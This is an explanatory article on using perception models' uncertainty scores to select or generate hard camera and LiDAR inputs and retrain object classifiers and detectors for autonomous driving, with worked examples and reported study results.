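# Using a model's uncertainty to generate hard test inputs and retrain object perception in autonomous driving

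## What the method does and the terms it uses

A self-driving car uses perception models, which are neural networks that classify or locate nearby objects in camera images or LiDAR scans. LiDAR is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Developers can test a perception model by looking for inputs for which its output is uncertain, meaning that it spreads probability over several answers. They can select these inputs from recorded data or create them by altering a recording in small steps. They then add the inputs to the training data and retrain the model, hoping that it will classify similar inputs correctly and with less uncertainty.

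In an example with invented numbers, a car's LiDAR returns 80 points from a cyclist 30 metres ahead, and a classifier gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.92. A search program shifts some of the points by a few centimetres, checks the output, and repeats this until the classifier gives 0.50 to "cyclist" and 0.46 to "pedestrian". The object is still a cyclist, so the altered scan keeps that label and is added to the training set. In *Towards robust autonomous driving systems through adversarial test set generation*, Unal, Catak and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment of this kind on LiDAR objects from nine classes, including bicycles and pedestrians.

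The whole procedure has five steps.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | A trained perception model and an input | An uncertainty score: a number that should be high when the model is likely to be wrong |
| Choose or generate | Uncertainty scores, and recorded data to select from or to alter | Candidate hard inputs |
| Check | The candidates | Those that a real sensor could have recorded and whose labels are still correct |
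| Retrain | The checked inputs with their labels, and the original training data | A new version of the model |
| Test | The old and the new model, and data on which neither has trained | The change in accuracy and in uncertainty |

Generated scans don't need new labels, as newly chosen recordings do, because each inherits the label of the recording it came from. But unlike a recording, a generated scan may be physically impossible. A search program that looks only for a high uncertainty score can succeed by scattering the points until they resemble nothing, in which case high uncertainty is appropriate. LiDAR is especially prone to this problem because, as *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out, the valid scans of an object form only a small, constrained part of all possible point sets. The method therefore checks generated scans in a separate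 step.

Driving research has mostly used uncertainty for other purposes. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) lists the main ones as predicting crashes, detecting when conditions have drifted away from the training data, and balancing several training objectives. Crash prediction, for instance, is meant to warn of a model's mistakes without changing the model, while the five steps are meant to change it.

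### Images, point clouds and detection

A camera image is a grid of pixels with colour values. A LiDAR scan is a point cloud, a set of 3D points where laser pulses hit a surface. The points have no colour and get sparser with distance, and few or none come from behind the first solid surface.

nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, gives an idea of the quantities involved. Its cars carried six cameras and a LiDAR with 32 beams. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) counts about 1.4 million camera images, 390,000 LiDAR sweeps and 1.4 million labelled boxes around objects. The labels cover only the keyframes, two per second, so most of the recorded material has none. That surplus is what a developer searches when choosing hard inputs from existing data.

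Experiments on the procedure use two tasks, classification and detection. In classification, the model receives a single object already cropped from the scene and names its class. In detection, it receives the full scene and must both find and name the objects. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, define a detector as a system that jointly classifies and locates the relevant traffic participants in each frame. Both kinds of model can get the class wrong, but a detector can also miss a pedestrian, report one where there is none, or put the bounding box in the wrong place. A better score on cropped objects is weak evidence about those additional errors.

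To score a detector, the evaluator first matches predicted boxes to real objects. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume two boxes share divided by the area or volume they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. According to *CenterNet3D* (2020), KITTI, another widely used driving dataset, uses an IoU threshold of 0.7 for counting a predicted car as correct and 0.5 for a pedestrian.

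The same position error lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. If a detector places a box 0.3 metres too far to the side, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, seen from above, still has an IoU of 0.71, which passes. For a pedestrian whose box measures 0.6 by 0.6 metres, the same error gives 0.33, which fails, and an error of 0.6 metres gives 0. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, therefore drops IoU for matching and uses the distance between the centres of the two boxes on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

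After matching, precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reported. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and accepting boxes with lower scores usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area over the classes, and on nuScenes also over the four matching distances. KITTI and nuScenes use different matching rules, so their mAP scores can't be compared directly. An mAP score also can't be compared with a classifier's accuracy.

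*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) treated every KITTI car as a separate sample and discarded cars with fewer than ten LiDAR points, because its method has to fit a surface to the points. That left 6,864 cars for training and 6,544 for validation. The discarded cars, which have the fewest LiDAR points, would be especially useful in a study of uncertainty.

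Developers divide their data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make decisions during development, such as when to stop training or how strongly to alter an input. They keep the test set for the end, because a model can memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones. nuScenes has 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, according to *PoIFusion* (2024). Each scene belongs to only one set because consecutive frames of one drive are nearly identical. Training on an input made by altering a test object would also leak test data into the training set.

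### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A perception model can be unsure for two reasons. Data uncertainty (also called "aleatoric") comes from the input itself, for example from blur or from a truck that hides half the object. Model uncertainty ("epistemic") comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Retraining helps only with model uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017) explain in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that enough data can eliminate model uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

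Feng and colleagues give driving examples of both kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty should be high for a distant object with only a few LiDAR reflections, and for a camera image taken at night. Model uncertainty should be high for an object of a kind absent from the training set. For a model trained in Europe, one example is a motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but very rare in Western Europe. Kendall and Gal had a network assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, and their pictures show that the two uncertainties can be high in different parts of the same image. Data uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and far from the camera, whereas model uncertainty was high at pixels that were difficult to interpret. In one case the network failed to recognise the footpath, and only model uncertainty increased there.

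Whether retraining can help with the cyclist in the opening example depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the classifier is uncertain because it has seen few cyclists leaning into a turn, more examples of them should help. But if the scan holds six points that a pedestrian could equally have produced, training on more such scans can at best teach the classifier to give the two classes equal probability. An uncertainty score that mixes the two kinds will rank both scans as hard.

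Kendall and Gal observe that very large training sets remove most of the model uncertainty, and that much of what remains is data uncertainty. This suggests that the procedure can help most with rare objects and rare conditions, and less with ordinary cars on ordinary roads.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the usual split a modelling convention because the same variability may count as either kind, depending on the type of model and the features it receives. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that more data of the same sort cannot reduce data uncertainty, but measuring something additional can. For example, six LiDAR points may never be enough to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, but a camera image of the same moment might be.

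### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an input altered on purpose so that the model errs, while the correct label stays the same. The alteration is usually small, and a perturbation budget sets the largest change allowed.

The best-known recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

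x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, such as the pixel values of an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the trained model's parameters. J is the loss, which training tries to minimize and which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ J has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1, or 0, according to its sign. ε is the perturbation budget, and x* is the adversarial input. Each pixel value changes by ε in the direction that increases the loss, or stays the same if its gradient is zero. A program then clips the result to the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for an ordinary 8-bit image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

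For a small change to the image, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's change multiplied by its gradient entry. If no value may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every value changes by exactly ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, so the method needs only the signs. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes do so much damage. With n input values and weights of average size m, the model's internal signal shifts by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

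A network can misread an adversarial input without being uncertain about it. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, one of their networks misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These are confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a low uncertainty score, and a search for uncertain inputs would miss most of them. The method above is loss-guided generation, because it changes the input to increase the loss. Uncertainty-guided generation changes the input to increase the uncertainty score instead, so the two can produce different inputs. Road scenes are very different from digits, but the same logic applies.

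*Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues, 2020) treats deliberate attacks and natural disturbances, such as fog, darkness or a failing sensor, as separate problems. An attacker looks for the worst case, and may know the model's parameters or may have to work by sending it queries. Fog is a problem because examples are scarce. The paper reports that thick fog occurs in only 0.01% of typical driving in North America, so developers struggle to collect enough images of it and often add synthetic fog to clear ones. Training a model to withstand an attack such as the fast gradient sign method does not teach it anything about fog, so readers need to check which kind of "robustness" a paper measured.

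### Where the procedure comes from

The method draws on software testing and adversarial training. In software testing, a good test exposes a fault with little effort. *Generating Latent Space Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks* (2025) applies this idea to driving networks, asking for test cases that resemble real data and reveal failures efficiently. Adversarial training adds altered inputs to a model's training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared it to active learning, in which the model's outputs determine which new examples people should label. In adversarial training, however, each altered input keeps the label of the original, so nobody has to label it. This saves effort but is safe only if the alteration has not turned the object into something else.

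*A LiDAR Point Cloud Generator* (2018) is an early driving example that used most of the loop. It placed simulated cars at many positions around the sensor, mapped where a network's IoU fell below 0.65, added point clouds with cars at those positions to the training set, and retrained the network. IoU rose at most positions. However, it chose the positions by measured error rather than uncertainty, which was possible because the true position of every car is available in simulation. It also used the same validation set to find the weak positions and to measure the improvement, so the result probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat.

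Uncertainty is an attractive guide because a developer can compute it without correct answers, even for millions of unlabelled frames. Using it to choose training data assumes that a model learns most from the inputs it is least sure of. Unal and colleagues adopt a version of this assumption from work on software testing by Ma and colleagues, who argue that the most critical test inputs are those with high uncertainty. But an input that is critical for testing is not necessarily useful for training. Checking the assumption would require retraining copies of one model on equal numbers of extra inputs, using the most uncertain inputs for one copy, randomly chosen inputs for another, and loss-guided inputs for a third. An improvement over the original model would be much weaker evidence, since almost any additional labelled data might produce one.

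## Measuring how uncertain a perception model is

Every later step depends on the uncertainty score, and developers can choose from many. Gillis and Trappenberg sort the methods behind these scores into five families: Bayesian neural networks (which learn a probability distribution over their weights), Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, approximations of ensembles that take less computation, and methods that need only the last layer or a single pass. The simplest scores require none of these methods because they use only the probabilities that an ordinary classifier already returns.

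### Scores from a single output

A classifier's final step, the softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities p₁ to p_K for the K classes, which add up to 1. Three common scores use nothing else:

- Least confidence: 1 − max pₖ, where max pₖ is the highest softmax probability
- Predictive entropy: H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ
- DeepGini: 1 − Σ pₖ²

All three are 0 when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has the same amount. Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and its maximum for K classes is ln K, or 2.20 nats for nine classes. DeepGini, which comes from software testing, is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities would differ.

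Least confidence, entropy and DeepGini always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose a classifier gives one object 0.5 for "cyclist", 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "car", and gives another object 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Least confidence is higher for the first object (0.5 against 0.4) because it depends only on the highest probability. Entropy is higher for the second (0.95 nats against 0.69), and so is DeepGini (0.56 against 0.50).

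These scores take almost no extra computation, since the model has to run once on each input anyway. Their weakness is that they rely on softmax outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) warns that these outputs mix data uncertainty with model uncertainty and are often overconfident, even for inputs far from the training data. The misread digits in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment would have had an average least-confidence score of 0.024.

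### Scores from repeated outputs

Dropout is a training technique that turns off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also uses it after training, running the same input through the network T times with different units turned off each time, to get T sets of probabilities. A deep ensemble gets its sets of probabilities from several networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights.

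Write pₜₖ for the probability of class k in pass t, and p̄ₖ for its mean over the passes. Two scores then measure disagreement:

- Variance: Vₖ = (1/T) Σₜ (pₜₖ − p̄ₖ)²
- Mutual information: MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Mutual information is the entropy of the mean probabilities over all passes minus the mean entropy of the individual passes. It is 0 when all passes give the same probabilities, even if each pass is highly uncertain. For an ensemble, t indexes the networks instead of the passes.

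In a hypothetical example, two objects are each either a cyclist or a pedestrian, and the mean probability of "cyclist" is 0.6 for both.

| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cyclist" | 0.6 in every pass | 0.2 in half the passes, 1.0 in the other half |
| Least confidence of the mean | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DeepGini of the mean | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.673 nats | 0.673 nats |
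| Mean entropy of the passes | 0.673 nats | 0.250 nats |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.423 nats |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |

For object B, a pass that gives 0.2 has an entropy of 0.500 nats and a pass that gives 1.0 has an entropy of 0, so the mean entropy is 0.250 nats. The mutual information is therefore 0.673 − 0.250 = 0.423 nats. The variance is 0.16 because every pass gives a value 0.4 away from the mean value.

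Object B is the better candidate for retraining. Each pass works like a slightly different model that fits the training data about equally well. For object A, all these versions give the same odds of 60 to 40, as expected if the scan itself is ambiguous. One more label would add little information. For object B, the versions give conflicting answers, so the training data does not determine how to classify such an object. A correct label would be strong evidence against about half of them.

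The passes can still agree on a wrong answer, because they all rely on the same training data and can share its gaps. If every pass classifies a pedestrian as a traffic cone with probability 0.99, entropy, variance and mutual information are all close to 0, and the developer overlooks the error.

Methods that compare repeated outputs need more computation. Monte Carlo dropout multiplies the running time by T and works only on a network with dropout layers. An ensemble also multiplies the training time and the memory. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which trained ten networks to predict how bumper beams deform, describes ensembles as widely regarded as the strongest practical baseline, although each member needs a complete training run. The Laplace approximation avoids retraining. It starts from a trained network and estimates which nearby weights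 would fit the data nearly as well. According to *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026), the difficulty is computing the Hessian, a very large matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and developers usually approximate it.

Feature density needs only one pass through the network per input. The network turns each input into a feature vector, a list of numbers that the last layer uses to choose a class. The developer collects these vectors for the whole training set and fits a probability distribution to them. A new input gets a high uncertainty score if its vector lies where the training vectors are sparse. This score is meant to measure model uncertainty directly, without comparing the predictions of different versions of the model.

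### Scores for a detector's boxes

A detector's list of boxes can change from pass to pass, so a program must decide which boxes show the same object before it can average the results. *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking the tests of robot software, matches two boxes if their IoU is above 0.5 and their labels are the same.

The label condition can hide the disagreement the developer wants to measure. If a detector labels an object "cyclist" in half the passes and "pedestrian" in the other half, the program treats it as two objects. The label never changes within each group, so the class score can make the detector look confident.

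Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested combining repeated outputs from a camera detector and a LiDAR detector on nuScenes. They used six dropout passes or six ensemble members, clustered boxes of the same class, discarded boxes with no match, and averaged the rest. The camera detector's mAP fell from 38.3 to 36.9 with dropout and 33.2 with the ensemble, and the LiDAR detector's fell from 54.5 to 51.8 and 50.8, respectively. The researchers attribute the drop to the clustering, which merged nearby objects such as traffic cones and barriers. Doubling the number of passes to twelve did not help. Earlier work had reported better results on KITTI, which has three classes, compared with ten in nuScenes.

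Class and position need separate uncertainty scores. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) points out that a detector can classify an object correctly but locate it badly, or the reverse. For example, it may classify an object as a truck with high confidence but predict the position of the truck's hidden rear end with high uncertainty. For position, Lu and colleagues use two measures from repeated passes. Total variance is the sum of the variances of the box coordinates. Predictive surface is the area of the smallest convex shape that encloses the corresponding box corners from all passes.

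A detector can also learn to predict the variance of its own boxes. For a predicted coordinate x̂, a true coordinate x₀ and a predicted variance σ², Beemelmanns and colleagues train with the loss

L = (x̂ − x₀)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the second stops the network from predicting a huge σ everywhere. If the box is off by 0.3 metres, the loss is 2.20 for σ = 0.1, −0.70 for σ = 0.3 and 0.05 for σ = 1, so the loss is lowest when σ matches the network's typical error. Predicting the variance takes one forward pass and mostly captures data uncertainty, but the developer must add an output to the detector and train it.

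Beemelmanns and colleagues compared the methods by checking how often the true position fell inside the predicted range, which should be 90% of the time for a 90% range. For the centres of the camera detector's boxes, the average gap between the stated and actual share was 4.4 percentage points with predicted variances, 28.9 with the ensemble and 35.9 with dropout. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the sampling methods if the developer only wants to rank boxes, because a variance that is ten times too small for every box still ranks them correctly.

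Some developers can see only a detector's final boxes, for instance when they buy it from a supplier. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, change an image's appearance several times without moving anything in it, pair up the boxes that the detector draws on the different versions, and average their IoU. A low average suggests an unreliable result. They used the score to choose the better of two detectors on each KITTI image, and compared these choices with those from a measure that needs labels. The choices matched in 94.7% of cases, but at that setting the score produced a choice for only 36% of the images where the labels showed a clear winner. At a setting that covered 67% of those images, the match rate fell to 75.1%. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies a related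 idea to single objects, scoring each by the variance of detection over altered versions of it.

### One score for a whole frame

Developers usually select whole frames for labelling, so they must combine each frame's object scores into one. The usual choices are the sum, the mean and the maximum. In this invented example, each ranks a different frame first.

| Frame | Object scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
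|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park with 20 cars | 0.10 each | **2.00** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Street with a cyclist and 4 cars | 0.65 for the cyclist, 0.05 for each car | 0.85 | 0.17 | **0.65** |
| Empty road with one distant object | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.50 |

Summing the uncertainties of all objects in a frame favours crowded frames, even if every object is easy to detect. Taking the mean favours frames with few objects, because easy cars dilute the score of a difficult cyclist. The maximum preserves the cyclist's score, but a single false detection can then determine the frame's rank. *Uncertainty Aware Active Learning for Reconfiguration of Pre-trained Deep Object-Detection Networks* (2023) notes this sensitivity to outliers but uses the maximum because it had performed better in earlier experiments. As a compromise, *Classification Committee for Active Deep Object Detection* (2023) averages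 only the few most uncertain objects in each image.

Class and position scores can have different units. Entropy is in nats, while a box variance may be in square metres or square pixels. If the scores are combined without rescaling, the one with the larger values will dominate the ranking. *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection via Probabilistic Modeling* (2021) computed four scores, covering data and model uncertainty for both class and position. Of the combinations it tried, taking the highest of the four scores selected the most useful training images.

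The formulas use the probabilities or coordinates of a detected box, so an object the detector misses gets no score. In *Towards Rapid Prototyping and Comparability in Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* (2022), for example, frame scores count only the boxes left after the detector has removed duplicates and low-confidence candidates. A frame with one clearly visible car and one missed pedestrian can therefore rank among the easiest in the dataset.

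Frames without any detected boxes need their own rule. *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* (2018) gives them an uncertainty of 0 when it adds up scores, so it selects them last. Manoharan and colleagues give them an agreement of 0, which puts them among the least reliable. Neither rule can distinguish an empty road from one where the detector missed every object. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that a badly degraded image may yield few or no boxes, so a lack of detections isn't evidence that the detector is working.

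Repeated passes can help if the detector finds the object in at least some of them. An object that appears in one pass out of six is a strong candidate for labelling, but the clustering rule in *Query2Uncertainty* deletes such boxes. Another option is to use the boxes that the detector rejected. Many detectors start from a fixed set of candidate boxes, called anchors, and reject most of them. *Capturing Object Detection Uncertainty in Multi-Layer Grid Maps* (2019) proposes, as future work, estimating uncertainty at every anchor and using it to estimate the probability of a missed object. This may not be simple, because *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found five different mechanisms by which anchor-based detectors miss objects.

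### Scores for LiDAR points and objects

A model that classifies cropped LiDAR objects returns one set of probabilities per object, so the formulas for a single classification apply unchanged. A segmentation model assigns a class to every point in the scan, and each point has its own uncertainty score. This partly solves the problem of missed objects. If the model mistakes a pedestrian's points for vegetation, those points still have probabilities, and their entropy may be high.

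Averaging over the whole scan would lose that signal. If the 80 points on a cyclist each have an entropy of 0.69 nats and all the other points in a 30,000-point scan have 0, the mean for the scan is 0.002 nats. It is better to average over small neighbourhoods or over the points of each object, and then look for the highest average.

Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026), in *Role-Based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models*, compute a score for each point without using a network. For every point, their program looks at the neighbours within 25 centimetres and calculates 14 numbers that describe the local shape, such as how flat, how line-like and how vertical it is. It then fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the training points. The score of a point with descriptors x is

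u = −max over classes c of ln N(x; μ_c, Σ_c)

where N is the Gaussian density and μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of class c. A point scores high if its surroundings look unlike the typical shape of every known class. The score is a kind of density estimate, but on hand-designed descriptors instead of a network's features, so it is available before training and is the same for every model.

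The study used the score both as an extra input to the network and as a weight in the training loss. It covered two datasets scanned from aircraft (Vaihingen and AHN3) and two scanned from road vehicles (Paris-Lille-3D and Toronto-3D), each with separate areas for training and testing. The main measure was mean IoU, which here compares sets of points instead of boxes and weights each class equally.

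On Toronto-3D, the extra input raised the mean IoU of a small network from 0.346 to 0.375, and the loss weight raised it to 0.372. The gains came from rare, thin objects. With the extra input, IoU rose from 0.008 to 0.316 for overhead wires and from 0 to 0.280 for poles. But the IoU for cars dropped from 0.617 to 0.414 and overall accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.3%, which would be a poor trade-off for a self-driving car.

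Two stronger networks, PointNet++ and RandLA-Net, did not have this drawback on Toronto-3D. Their mean IoU rose on all four datasets, though by less than 0.02 except for PointNet++ on Vaihingen, where it rose from 0.345 to 0.428. The small network's results are less reliable because the researchers chose its random seed by its score on the test data, whereas they averaged results over three seeds for the other two networks.

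They also checked whether errors occurred where the uncertainty score was high, by counting the small patches of points that were either mostly correct with low uncertainty or mostly wrong with high uncertainty. On Paris-Lille-3D, the loss weight raised the share of such patches for the small network from 54% to 70%, while mean IoU fell from 0.101 to 0.097. Both models used the same uncertainty map, so the increase came entirely from a change in where the errors occurred.

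The study did not test the retraining procedure, since it did not select or generate any hard inputs. Its loss weight also does nearly the reverse of what the procedure calls for, because it counts the most typical training point fully and the most unusual one not at all. The score is independent of the network, so retraining leaves it unchanged and a developer can't use it to tell whether the network has become less uncertain. If the developer refits the Gaussians with the new data included, the score will tend to fall near the new examples whether or not the network has learned from them.

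Sparse scans are another obstacle. In the AHN3 test area, 61% of the points had too few neighbours within 25 centimetres to give valid descriptors. Points on distant pedestrians and cyclists in a vehicle's LiDAR scan could easily have the same problem.

### How the scores behave on corrupted data

An uncertainty score is most valuable, and most likely to fail, when conditions differ from the training data. Researchers often test a score by corrupting images and checking whether it rises. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random corrupted image scores higher than a random clean one, where guessing gives 50%.

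Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025), in *OCCUQ*, ran such a test on nuScenes camera images with five types of corruption, each at three strengths. Their model divided the space around the car into half-metre cubes and predicted what, if anything, each cube contained, instead of drawing boxes.

| Score | AUROC, whole scene corrupted | AUROC, front camera corrupted | Running time | Memory |
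|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one pass | 54.1% | 50.0% | 0.42 s | 7.1 GB |
| Highest softmax probability, one pass | 55.4% | 50.2% | 0.42 s | 7.1 GB |
| Entropy, 5 dropout passes | 63.0% | 51.2% | 2.11 s | 7.1 GB |
| Entropy, ensemble of 5 | 69.6% | 55.3% | 2.11 s | 35.5 GB |
| Feature density, one pass | 80.2% | 57.8% | 0.45 s | 7.1 GB |

Feature density clearly performed best when the whole scene was corrupted, and it required almost no extra computation. When only the front camera was affected, every score did little better than guessing. Heidrich and colleagues used the entropy of the mean for dropout and the ensemble, so the table does not show how well mutual information would have done. The ensemble also predicted the contents of the cubes slightly better than the single model, with a mean IoU of 0.221 against 0.208 on clean data. All members fill in the same grid, so their predictions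 can be combined without matching boxes. The ensemble's improvement under these conditions supports the view that clustering caused the losses in *Query2Uncertainty*.

Becker and colleagues found a similar order on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, when they corrupted the images at five strengths. The first three scores in the table come from each image's top three detections, and the last two from the detector's internal features.

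| Score | AUROC, weakest corruption | AUROC, strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Detection confidence (RetinaNet) | 52.9% | 77.7% |
| Class entropy (Faster R-CNN) | 54.7% | 77.6% |
| Summed box variance (RetinaNet) | 52.6% | 65.4% |
| Activation histograms of internal features (YOLOv10) | 64.4% | 86.2% |
| Their own monitor (YOLOv10) | 88.6% | 97.1% |

Their monitor had an advantage because they trained it on artificially degraded images, though not with the corruptions used in the test. The low values for weak corruption are not necessarily a fault in the other scores, because a detector that still finds every object in a slightly blurred photograph should remain confident. AUROC on corrupted images measures how well a score identifies bad images, but a developer who wants training data needs to identify bad predictions.

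The same score can also behave differently across detectors. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested detectors on COCO-O, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar styles. For Faster R-CNN, mean entropy rose from 0.796 on ordinary photographs to 1.569 on tattoos. It hardly changed for YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, even though their accuracy fell sharply. A rule such as "label every image with an entropy above 1" would work for Faster R-CNN but might select almost no images for the other two.

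When images are corrupted, a model's uncertainty score can rise by too little to reflect its loss of accuracy. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images for classification. Under the strongest corruption, the accuracy of a network with Monte Carlo dropout fell from 93.6% to 57.8%. The entropy of its predictions nearly quadrupled, from 0.120 to 0.449, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 2 to 25 percentage points. Deep ensembles did best on accuracy, calibration and recognising unfamiliar images.

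On driving data, Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the corresponding gap for detectors under ten kinds of sensor corruption. It grew from 8.6 to 13.0 points for the camera detector and from 15.5 to 22.5 for the LiDAR detector. The coverage gap for the predicted variances of box centres grew less, from 4.4 to 5.1 points for the camera detector and from 4.7 to 6.4 for the LiDAR detector. The main tables for corrupted data leave out dropout and ensembles, so they don't show whether repeated passes would help a driving detector in bad weather.

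For classifying single objects, mutual information is the best-justified score because it responds to uncertainty that training can reduce. For detectors in crowded scenes, box matching makes mutual information less reliable, and feature density is more promising. These recommendations are based on how the scores work and on tests with corrupted data, not on comparisons of retrained models.

| Access to the model | Computing budget | Purpose | Score |
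|---|---|---|---|
| Final boxes only | Several passes on altered images | Find frames with unstable boxes | Agreement between boxes |
| Class probabilities | One pass | Rank a large archive quickly | Entropy or DeepGini |
| A network with dropout layers | About 5 to 10 passes | Find objects that retraining could help with | Mutual information over passes |
| Full control of training | Several training runs, plus one pass per member | The same, with more reliable estimates | Mutual information over an ensemble |
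| Internal features and the training data | One pass, after one run over the training set | Find inputs unlike the training data | Feature density |
| Permission to add an output and retrain | One pass | Find boxes with uncertain positions | Predicted box variance |
| No model, only labelled LiDAR scans | Shape descriptors for every point | Find unusual shapes before training | Density of shape descriptors |

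## Choosing hard inputs from existing data

Once a developer can score inputs, the simplest way to find hard ones is to search existing data. This data can be unlabelled recordings, such as the nuScenes frames between the labelled keyframes, or images that a program has already altered. A good ranking saves labelling work for recordings and mainly saves training time for altered images, which already have labels.

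### The selection loop

Selection is a form of active learning. It repeats the same steps until the labelling budget runs out:

1. Train the model on the labelled data, and set aside a test set that plays no part in the selection.
2. Run the model on every input in the pool and compute each input's uncertainty score.
3. Sort the pool by score and take the top b inputs, where b is the batch size.
4. Label these inputs and move them from the pool to the training set.
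5. Retrain the model, then return to step 2 with the new version.

Choosing a batch size means balancing up-to-date scores against the number of training runs. The scores are computed before the model trains on the batch, so they go out of date once it learns from the new labels. Adding one input at a time would keep them current but require a training run for every label. Working through a pool of 50,000 inputs takes ten rounds with batches of 5,000 and a hundred with batches of 500. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) started with 10,000 labelled images, added 5,000 per round, and rescored the pool after every round.

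In step 5, the developer can train a new model from scratch or continue training the existing one. Continuing takes less compute, but updates to the model usually get smaller as training goes on, so data added late has less influence than the original data. For this reason, Ma and colleagues started from scratch each time.

### Early comparisons with random choice

In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) trained four networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and ranked new digits from EMNIST, an extended version. They ranked them using softmax entropy, entropy over 10 or 100 dropout passes, and a "surprise" score. To compute the surprise score, they found the training example of the predicted class nearest to the new input in the network's feature space, then divided the distance between the two by the distance from that example to the nearest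 example of another class.

They first checked whether the rankings put misclassified digits near the top. On their measure, a perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random order would get between 51% and 58% on these networks. Softmax entropy got 94.8% on the most accurate network and 87.9% on the least accurate, and the other scores came within about four points of softmax entropy.

They then retrained each network with 600 extra digits, equal to 1% of the training set. The table shows accuracy on EMNIST.

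| Network | Before | 600 random digits | Softmax entropy | 100 dropout passes | Surprise (last layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.74% | 97.48% | 97.95% | 98.06% | 98.18% |
| B | 89.66% | 95.66% | 96.78% | 96.26% | 97.35% |
| C | 86.14% | 95.02% | 94.65% | 94.50% | 95.02% |
| D | 72.90% | 90.57% | 89.93% | 88.26% | 91.87% |

Retraining on randomly chosen digits produced most of the improvement in every network. On networks A and B, choosing digits by any of the scores beat random choice, by up to 1.75 points. On network D, the weakest, choosing by softmax entropy or dropout did worse than random choice. Byun and colleagues suggest that unusual cases help a network that generalises well, while a poor one still learns more from ordinary cases.

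Even these small differences are uncertain. The researchers didn't repeat the retraining runs or test for statistical significance. They also took the extra digits from the test set, which favours the uncertainty scores. They either removed the hardest digits, which made the remaining test set easier, or left them in and tested the networks on digits from the training data.

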